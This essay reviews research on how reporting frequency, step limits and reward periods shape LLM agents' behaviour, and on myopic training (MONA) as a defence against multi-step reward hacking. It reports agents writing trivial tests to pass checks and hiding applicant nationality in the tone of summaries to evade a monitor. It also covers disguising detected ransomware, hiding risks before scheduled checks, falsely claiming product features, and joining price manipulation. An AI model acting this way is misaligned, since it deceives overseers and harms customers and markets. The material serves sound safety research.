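### What trading agents do

Trading agents see their gains and losses constantly, but most studies of them haven't varied how often they see them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents on past market data, and in the crash of 2020 they sold near the bottom. A loss-averse investor who checks prices too often might do this, but so would an agent that simply sells whatever is falling.

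Instructions had a clearer effect. In every comparison, adding one rule about cash to the prompt lowered the share of its money that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, held in stocks. Chance also had a large effect. The gap in final results between two runs of the same model with different random seeds was more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 test. If an experiment ran each reporting schedule only a few times, differences due to chance could therefore easily look like effects of the schedule.

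Frequent decisions can cost an agent money even if it isn't loss-averse. The agents in *MemTrial* (2026) chose a new portfolio every month, and each time they moved about half of their money away from an equal split between assets. After trading costs and a penalty for risk, they trailed the equal split by 0.33 to 0.42 percentage points a month. Trading costs accounted for over a third of the gap. The agents took more risk than the equal split in this test, but were more defensive in a version where the prompt showed only eight assets.

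An agent's memory could also make the reporting interval matter. Zheng, a finance researcher, found that good memories biased an AI investor's decisions upwards and bad memories biased them downwards. An agent that stores every report will have many more losses to recall from daily reports than from yearly ones, even if its total result is the same. Those losses might make it more cautious, but it will also have more gains to recall, so the net effect is hard to predict.

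*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working paper, had a small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, run a simulated silver-trading desk, with market updates every 15 minutes. On the first trading morning, some agents got a memo from management reporting a $4 million loss and saying the desk would close after another loss. Others read that the desk had made $4 million and would expand after another gain. These memos raised trading volume to between 10 and 19 times its level under a neutral memo.

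Margolin points out that the memos changed the reported results and their consequences as well as the wording. An agent whose desk will close after another loss effectively has a floor on its next result, which could change the best strategy even for a risk-neutral agent. Volume also rose after reports of a profit, so loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. Higher volume doesn't necessarily mean more risk, since an agent can buy and sell many times while holding only a small position.

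In another of Margolin's experiments, the conditions differed less. A trader at another bank asked the agent to help manipulate the silver price, and the agent traded in the requested direction 5% of the time. This rose to 25% when the messages also emphasised losses that both banks would otherwise suffer. When they emphasised gains instead, the rate was 10%, not significantly different from 5%. This model was therefore sensitive to talk of losses, but all the agents got market updates equally often, so the experiment did not test the effect of reporting frequency.

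### How to isolate the effect of reports

A clean test would vary reports and decisions separately, as Schwaiger and colleagues did with people. One option is to use a hundred coin tosses and four groups of agents:

| | Result after every toss | Total after a hundred tosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses a stake for every toss** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Chooses one stake for all hundred** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

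Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of reports on agents that can change their stake at any time. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether expecting frequent reports changes the stake that agents choose when they must commit in advance. Agents would need new money for each toss, because a running balance would reveal the results to group 2.

Researchers would have to measure a model's loss aversion (λ) first, and should then choose a bet that suits it. A coin toss that wins 105 or loses 100 would suit many of the models tested so far. Under the simple rule, an agent with a λ between 1.05 and about 1.8 refuses one toss but accepts a hundred together. The original lottery would not reveal this kind of difference in a model with a λ of 1.1.

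The prompts would have to be alike except in how often they report results. Agents that get a report after every toss have more text in their prompts, so the others should get messages of the same length that contain no results. All groups should see the same sequence of wins and losses. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to act like a person, and the bet should look different enough from published experiments that the model is unlikely to recognise it.

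Comparing the groups' first stakes would help to explain any effect. Before the first toss, agents in groups 1 and 2 differ only in the reporting schedule they expect. If their first stakes differ, expecting frequent reports is enough to change their behaviour, as it seems to have been for people in the original experiment. If a difference appears only later, the agents are probably reacting to the results in their prompts.

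If the effect were 0.28 standard deviations, as in one version of the large human retest, the test would need about 200 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. That many runs would be cheap, but 200 runs of one model can't replace 200 different people, because they only show how that model responds to one prompt. Another model or a slightly different wording might give the opposite result, so the test would need several reasoning and conversational models, each given many versions of the prompt.

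## What do short training episodes teach language-model agents?

A deadline can affect an agent through its training as well as through its prompt. Developers train language-model agents on rollouts, in which the agent attempts a task by clicking, searching or running code for up to a fixed number of steps. It usually receives a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt that reaches the limit also scores 0, even if it was one step from succeeding. Bootstrapping at the limit would correct for this, but some popular methods for language models, including GRPO, don't produce the value estimate that bootstrapping requires.

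A hypothetical web agent can answer after four steps and be right half the time, or take four more steps to check an alternative and be right 80% of the time. At first it does each equally often. A simple training method keeps the successful attempts and teaches the agent to imitate them. With a limit of ten steps, about 62% of the successes include the check, so the agent learns to check more often. With a limit of five, it can't finish the check, so it learns to answer straight away. The reward doesn't penalize extra steps, so this difference comes entirely from the limit.

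### Limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. The agents used Gemma 3 12B, a small model. They were trained on 750 tasks and tested on 62 others, with up to 30 steps for each, though most tasks need about six.

The researchers first tested whether extra steps helped. Whenever the untrained agent declared a task finished, they asked it to think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of computation for longer reasoning before each action, or for choosing among several candidate actions, raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. Another click can give the agent new information, which more reasoning cannot do. Asking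 too many times did harm, though, because the agent began to abandon correct answers.

One experiment compared agents trained with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The five-step agent learned quickly, but further training made it worse. When tested with a 30-step limit, it often stopped too early. Training with a short limit can therefore teach an agent to stop early even when it later has more steps. The five-step limit also yields fewer and shorter successes to learn from, which may explain part of the decline.

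Stopping sooner can be a sign that an agent has improved. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's attempts became shorter during training because it had learned the tasks and needed to explore less.

The 20-step agent learned slowly. Early in training it favoured going back and trying random links, presumably because its successful attempts contained many such actions. The longer limit helped on a content-management site where agents had to look around, but made little difference on the forum.

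Short rollouts can also hide the value of remembering what exploration reveals. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a memory system for game-playing agents on rollouts of either two or five turns. The five-turn version outperformed the two-turn version only after the first few exploratory games, and its lead then kept growing.

### Why a long fixed limit did worst

In larger experiments, Shen and colleagues compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 with a limit that grew from 10 to 30. They trained separate agents for WebArena and for WebVoyager, a benchmark with 427 tasks on real websites. Language models generated the practice tasks, and another Gemma model judged which attempts had succeeded.

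| Training limit | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a fixed limit of 30 steps, the WebVoyager agent performed worse after training than before. One reason is noisy credit assignment. An agent that imitates a successful attempt copies every action in it, useful or not. If a task needs six steps, a ten-step success contains four unnecessary steps, but a 30-step success contains 24, or 80% of what the agent copies.

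The agents' behaviour during training fits this explanation. The 30-step agent soon began exploring aimlessly, while the ten-step agent's attempts kept getting shorter. The agent whose limit grew made shorter attempts at first, then longer ones as it went back and started new searches more often. When asked for an apple pie recipe with enough good reviews, this agent stuck with the first recipe it found while its limit was short. Later in training, it tried other recipes and returned to the list when one didn't meet the request.

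Exploring more helped only on some sites. On the recipe site, the agent with the growing limit completed 57% of tasks, compared with 26% for the ten-step agent. The ten-step agent did better on Amazon (74% compared with 48%) and GitHub (71% compared with 45%). On these two sites, the agent with the growing limit sometimes left to search the web when the site's own filters would have found the answer.

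It is also unclear how fast the step limit should grow. On the smaller set of WebArena tasks, adding one step per training round gave 29.5% success after ten rounds, while adding ten steps at a time gave 32.25%. The gap is less than two tasks out of 62. The slower schedule had also reached only about 20 steps by then, so its agent had less practice with long attempts.

### Where extra steps stop helping

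Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also report, in *AgentGym-RL*, that starting with a long limit led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and that training soon collapsed. They too raise the limit gradually.

A growing step limit still needs a maximum. To find one, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (*Elastic Horizon*, 2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters under fixed limits of between 10 and 80 steps. On AppWorld, where tasks involve several simulated everyday apps, the best of eight attempts scored about 17% with a limit of 10 steps and about 60% with a limit of 30. Scores then stayed level up to a limit of 60 steps. On BFCL, which tests calling software functions, scores were level between limits of 20 and 50 steps. Beyond these ranges, longer limits made training more expensive without improving the results.

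Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the step limit during training, based on the lengths of the agent's recent successes. The target limit is ten steps more than the length that 90% of those successes stay within. After each training step, the limit moves a tenth of the way towards the target. For example, if 90% of recent successes take 22 steps or fewer, the target is 32, and a limit of 50 falls to 48.2. In their experiments, the limit settled inside the level range whether it started at 10 or 50.

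Such a rule can still miss a slow strategy. An attempt that runs past the limit never counts as a success, so it can't raise the limit. If the agent usually succeeds within 22 steps and a better strategy needs 40, the limit settles at 32 and the better strategy always scores 0.

The main comparison included models of two sizes, and the scores are averages over eight attempts:

| Limit | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
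|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Growing in jumps, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Growing steadily, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Following the agent's successes | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The long fixed limit did better than the short one on AppWorld but worse on BFCL, so the poor result of the 30-step web agents doesn't hold for every task. Raising the limit in jumps, as Shen and colleagues did, was sometimes worse than either fixed limit. The adjustable limit did best throughout, but the comparison didn't include a fixed limit of 30, which might have done about as well. On AppWorld, a fixed limit of 30 scored about 60% in the earlier sweep, counting the best of eight attempts, and the adjustable limit scored 57% in the main comparison. The two figures may come from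 different tasks.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that searches the web and inspects images, raising its limit from 25 tool-using turns to 50 and then 75. Its average tool use rose from 14 calls to 22, and its test scores improved. An agent allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then got worse. The long limit may not have caused this decline, because the agent also trained with guidance from a stronger model. In a separate run with a limit of 25, scores also fell when the guidance continued for ten training steps instead of stopping after five, as it did in the main run.

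The main run also stalled eventually, by which time its limit was 75 turns. The agent had begun to repeat a narrow set of searches. Tang and colleagues returned to an earlier version of the model, lowered its learning rate and added a bonus for varied output, after which it improved again. An agent can therefore stop exploring even when it has plenty of turns left.

Long tasks also make success rare, so a single final reward teaches the agent little. An agent that gets each of five dependent steps right half the time succeeds in only one attempt in 32, but if it has already mastered the first four, it succeeds in one in two. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, applied this idea to school mathematics problems, chained so that each answer fed into the next. Training on single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to five raised a small model's accuracy on five-problem chains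 from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on single problems or only on the longest chains didn't improve accuracy on long chains. In their theoretical model, lengthening the chains gradually makes the data needed grow polynomially rather than exponentially with chain length, which is comparable to rewarding every step.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

A developer could also encourage useful detours by rewarding intermediate steps. This works best if the score reflects where a step leads. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the opening of an attempt by continuing from its last position several times and counting how often the agent finishes the task. If six of eight continuations succeed, and the average across all openings is three of eight, the opening scores 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, even if it included a step back. The paper combines this scoring with starting points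 that move gradually away from the goal. On simulated household tasks, a small model trained this way reached 90% success, compared with 73% for GRPO. However, the method needs successful example attempts to begin with.

Most step rewards come instead from a model that judges whether each step looks correct. Adding up these scores lets good-looking steps offset bad ones. If four planning steps score 0.5 each and a wrong solution scores −0.5, the total is 1.5, and more planning would raise it further. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that models trained on such sums learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics tests was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

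Cheng and colleagues instead score a solution by its worst step, so the wrong solution above scores −0.5 however much planning comes before it. With step scores alone, this method reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for rewarding correct final answers. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%.

Training on step scores alone still failed eventually. After about 270 updates, the model began to give empty replies or ones such as "Thank you.", and the scorer rated them highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which rated each step without information about whether anything would follow. But worst-step scoring also favours such replies, because a model that attempts nothing difficult has no bad step to lower its score.

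In principle, the rule discourages detours for the same reason. An extra step can lower the worst score but can't raise it, unless it improves the steps that follow. If each step has an independent 5% chance of looking wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 40% in a 10-step solution and 64% in a 20-step solution. A wrong turn counts in full even if the agent later corrects it. Mathematics tests can't show how much this matters for agents that have to explore.

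Models learn to exploit different reward formulas in different ways. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested four formulas, one of which based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps that looked correct. If one step in two is wrong, this part contributes 0.2 to the reward, but if the model splits its work so that one step in ten is wrong, it contributes 0.36. Depending on the formula, the models learned either to add steps or to squeeze everything into one. The best result came from a scorer that checked every step but kept the whole solution as the reward period, giving it a single verdict. Training with this scorer led to 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% from rewarding correct final answers.

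Rewarding individual steps can lead an agent to take unnecessary ones. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to search for evidence before judging an answer. The model searched too much when every tool use earned a reward, and too little when only the final judgement counted. Rewarding tool use only when the judgement was correct reduced both problems. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a judge rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retrying its work, which the agent can fake by rerunning the same test. To discourage this, automatic checks subtract 1 from the reward for tricks such as empty or repeated commands, and they never add to it.

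*WebSeer* (2025) explicitly penalizes repeated attempts by multiplying the reward by a factor α for every answer the agent submits. With α at 0.8, a first answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.48. Submitting a second answer raises the expected reward only if that answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Methods that reward individual steps need accurate scores for those steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, calculated the exact value of every move in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Rewarding moves by these values made agents much more reliable under tight limits. On BFCL, where nobody can calculate exact values, methods that gave credit to individual steps did about as well as GRPO. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive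 Reasoning* (2025) tried many kinds of step reward on models of three sizes and found none that worked.

Rewarding an agent over a longer period doesn't stop it from gaming the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that rewarding a chatbot for its next reply improves that reply but makes the conversation worse. When the researchers trained on whole conversations, the reward model's scores kept rising after a separate measure of quality had begun to fall.

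### What this implies about risk

These studies measure exploration and persistence, and none of them gives agents a choice between gambles. An agent that stops early may have learned only that late successes earn no reward, which is unrelated to how it weighs losses against gains.

A tight limit could still teach an agent to risk wrong answers as well as to use fewer steps. A wrong answer scores 0, the same as running out of time, so an agent with too few steps left to check its answer should guess, just as the car in the queue should overtake on its last step. Outside training, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

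A longer limit doesn't remove this incentive. An agent that Shen and colleagues trained with the growing limit had to find a software project from 2022. It noticed that the project it had found dated from 2021 but submitted it anyway. They attribute this to poor self-checking, but the reward also gave the agent no reason to withhold the answer.

Generous limits on episode length may encourage another kind of carelessness, because they give agents time to repair their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared a model's choices in identical situations before and after training with such limits. The trained model chose the better action only 43% of the time in FrozenLake and 47% in a programming task, but 66% and 67% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. Training had mainly improved the model's ability to recover, which is little use after a mistaken payment or a deleted database.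 Zhu and colleagues warn against relying on such agents when actions are irreversible.

When limited to a quarter of the usual steps, the trained model also lost its advantage, doing no better than the untrained model on any of four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the step limit during training, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and told the agent how many steps it had left. This raised the average success rate by 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the steps, without reducing it when they had all of them. It also largely prevented the decline in the quality of individual actions.

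## Why might an overseer choose short periods, and what do they miss?

Short training limits can teach an agent to stop too early, and short accounting periods can make it refuse good investments. An overseer may accept these drawbacks because an agent judged on many steps together can learn to use early steps to corrupt later judgements.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first one too.

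Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. An agent trained on its total reward learns to block the camera because it can then score twice, but an agent trained only on the reward for its next action has no incentive to, since blocking it earns nothing by itself.

The main attraction of short periods is that they can work even if the overseer doesn't recognise a reward hack. The usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, but an overseer may not understand a capable agent's plan well enough to notice. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later admired. The rules of Go define winning, so a baffling move that wins is a good one, but when the reward is flawed, a baffling plan with a high score could be either brilliant or a hack.

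Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of how actions affect later states and rewards to analyze incentives. They prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a learner trained one step at a time has an incentive to influence only the immediate result and the overseer's verdict on it. The second learner could still carry out a long hack if the first step happened to score well, or if the learner had picked up goals that its training didn't reward.

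### From human feedback to MONA

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, suggests that short-sighted agents might be less likely to do things like disable their supervision, because such plans may take several steps to benefit the agent. Two methods, TAMER and COACH, already trained agents on a person's feedback about each action. Someone who can't do a backflip could use these methods to teach an agent to do one.

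But the person then has to work out which actions lead to success, and this limits how inventive the agent can be. The person also has to foresee any long-term harm. Leike and colleagues preferred to have people judge outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argued for judging a system's reasoning steps instead of its final results. They said this would help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where developers don't have outcomes to train on, and in the long term would help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game outcome measures.

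Scoring each step doesn't remove the incentive for long hacks if the agent still maximises the sum of its scores. It can choose a first step that makes a high score easier to get on the second. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore also changes which scores count towards each action:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a set of software tests.
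2. The overseer scores it, adding an estimate of its future usefulness to any immediate reward. The overseer can ask the agent for an explanation or commission research, but can't use what actually happened next.
3. The learner updates its policy for that action using this score alone, as if the episode had ended there.
4. The run continues, and the learner treats the next action in the same way.

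If the overseer's estimate for an action equals the value of taking it and then acting perfectly, MONA finds the best policy. If the estimate equals the value of taking the action and then letting an expert take over, the agent's policy is at least as good as the expert's. The agent can always make the expert's choice and departs from it only for an action with a higher estimated value, so it can outperform the people who judge it.

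### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the camera game and on two tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the language-model tasks, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned a small reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and a larger one for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The ordinarily trained agent got a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

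In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

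The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide anything. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed the information through its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The agent's incentive to use nationality came from the later reward for the loan decision, which MONA removes.

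In the camera game, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead made hacking more common, but with inaccurate approval the agent had to look several steps ahead to complete the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In practice, a designer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess cautiously.

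These tests show that MONA can remove the incentive for a hack that needs several steps. They are weaker evidence of how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary work, because the researchers designed each task to contain such a hack, and the language-model tasks had only two steps.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines the camera game. In the original researchers' released data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA led to it in none. This confirms the published result but isn't an independent replication, because Heath didn't repeat those training runs in full.

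Heath also replaced the exact approval scores with scores from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. It may not have been competent enough to hack, so this result can't show whether learned approval prevents hacking.

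### When the overseer dislikes a loss

MONA makes the agent only as far-sighted as its overseer. An overseer who foresees all nineteen gains from the investment that costs 10 will approve it, but one who foresees only eight will score it −2, and the agent will learn to refuse it.

A loss-averse overseer can cause the same refusal even if their predictions are all correct. If they weight losses two and a half times as heavily as gains, the visible loss of 10 counts as 25, and the project scores −25 + 19 = −6. The same overseer might approve the project after looking only at its total of 9. Myopic loss aversion could pass in this way from the overseer to an agent that has none of its own. This is an inference from the human experiments, since the approval in the MONA tests came from language models, fixed rules and computed values, not from people.

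MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained this way to find AlphaGo's famous move. They propose MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

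MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, so the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which might be extremely short for very capable agents.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examines an earlier version of the idea, in which an AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. Overseers audit some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit affects only the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agrees that this would stop overseers from accidentally rewarding small, unnoticed attempts to gain money or influence.

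However, the AI would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and its explanations could gradually turn into manipulation. If it thinks for a long time before each proposal, it could also learn to plan in ways that would serve its own goals. Byrnes's strongest objection is that the AI might lose so much ability that it couldn't do anything significant. This assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and Byrnes warns that the argument may not apply to language models.

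### Ratings before and after the outcome

People often rate an AI's answer before they know how well it worked. These early ratings reward answers that raise people's hopes, even if the advice later fails. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which raters see a simulation of what would happen next before they give feedback.

Researchers trained shopping chatbots using feedback from a larger language model that played the customer. When the feedback was immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero. One of these chatbots falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. A chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes truthfully said that none of the televisions had it.

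Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, and could ask the chatbot about products' features and prices. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
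|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real value was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The first ratings were almost identical, so an overseer who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot.

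This seems to conflict with MONA's rule against using outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested dropping that rule in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, now to influence the fixed copy. Each action was still judged separately, but the score rewarded a two-step hack.

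The difference is what the agent can manipulate. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, though. An agent that takes many actions has more ways to produce an outcome that looks good for the wrong reasons.

Farquhar and colleagues regard flattering answers as a single-step hack. For very capable systems, they would keep approval based on predictions and use other methods to improve the overseer's judgement. For a chatbot giving shopping advice, the measured harm from early ratings seems more pressing.

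### How short reviews can favour hidden risk

A short review can also miss a rare loss. Suppose that at each step an agent can either earn a certain 0.5 or take a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 with probability 0.01. The gamble's average result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51.

The chance that twenty gambles in a row bring no loss is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Without a loss, the gambling agent earns 20 and the safe one 10, so an overseer who keeps whichever did better will usually keep the gambler. Over 250 steps, the chance of no loss falls to about 8%.

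This doesn't mislead a learner that trains on full totals, including every loss, and gathers plenty of data. The gamble's average is negative however anyone divides the steps. The danger comes from judging agents on a few reviews, or from limiting how much a bad review can reduce the reward. Suppose the agent receives the total of each review as a bonus if it is positive, and nothing otherwise:

| Steps per review | Chance of no loss | Average bonus for gambling | Bonus for playing safe |
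|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 16.4 | 10 |
| 250 | 8% | 40.5 | 125 |

Even a risk-neutral agent prefers the gamble under the shorter reviews, because a single loss wipes out only one review's bonus, but it prefers to play safe under the longer ones. Short periods therefore encourage risk here, whereas they discourage it in a loss-averse investor.

An overseer can review results often and still avoid this mistake by combining the reviews. Thirteen reviews of twenty steps cover 260 steps, and the chance that none of them contains a loss is only 7%. But rarer losses may require a much longer record. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the overseer needs about 300 steps if the probability is 1 in 100, and about 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. By then a loss may already have done damage, so the overseer has to examine what the agent is risking as well as what it has earned.

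Heath compares this kind of hidden risk to blocking the camera. A trading system might make small, steady gains while building up exposure to a rare catastrophe that its risk measures don't show. Heath proposes this scenario for future tests and did not observe it. MONA would help only if the overseer knew about the exposure. Otherwise, an agent trained only on immediate reward would completely ignore a loss that came several steps after the trade that caused it.

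### What each design gives up

An overseer doesn't have to use the same period for watching an agent, stopping it and rewarding it. The main options protect against different failures:

| Design | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent monitoring with reward on the total | Long investments stay worthwhile | The agent can still gain from gaming the total |
| Rolling window | The agent can't push a loss past a review date | Old losses drop out of the record |
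| Checks at known times | The agent has time to recover from early losses | It can hide its risks before each check |
| Checks at unknown times | The agent can't prepare for them | They can penalise good projects that are temporarily behind |
| Foresighted approval | The agent has less reason to plan long hacks | It can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |

An overseer can monitor a risk-neutral agent frequently without making it refuse the investment that costs 10, provided the reward depends only on the final total. But the overseer must still decide what to do when a monitor finds something wrong. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by sending ransomware, which a scanner then detects. If the developer penalizes the agent for what the scanner detects, ordinary training might teach it to disguise the code instead. Keeping the scanner's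 result out of the reward avoids this, but the overseer then has to correct the agent some other way, such as by stopping the run.

A rolling window covers the most recent steps and moves forward one step at a time. With a window of ten steps, the investment shows a loss in each of the first ten readings, from −10 up to −1, then a gain of 10 once the payment leaves the window. If every negative reading brings a fine, the agent pays ten fines for one investment, compared with only one under separate ten-step reviews. A rolling window also does little to reveal rare losses, since a twenty-step reading has an 82% chance of containing none.

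Projects that start with a loss do better when the agent knows when checks will happen, because it can plan to recover the loss before the next one. If checks instead happen at random, with a 5% chance after every step, and the project ends if its running total is negative at any check, the investment has a 40% chance of being cancelled before it breaks even.

Unannounced checks work better for finding hidden risks, if the overseer looks at the agent's actions as well as its results. An agent that takes the gamble with rare losses at every step has a 99.4% chance of being checked at least once within a hundred steps. An overseer who can recognise the gamble will catch it at that check, probably before any loss, but one who sees only that step's result will see a gain 99 times out of 100. An overseer could therefore inspect risks at random times and judge profits at fixed dates, though the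 agent might still learn to disguise the risks.

With foresighted approval, an overseer can reject the gamble even earlier. An overseer who knows the odds scores it −0.51 when the agent first proposes it, and can give the investment its full value of 9 on the same day. But an overseer who has seen only twenty successful gambles might score the next one +1, and the agent has an incentive to encourage that mistake.
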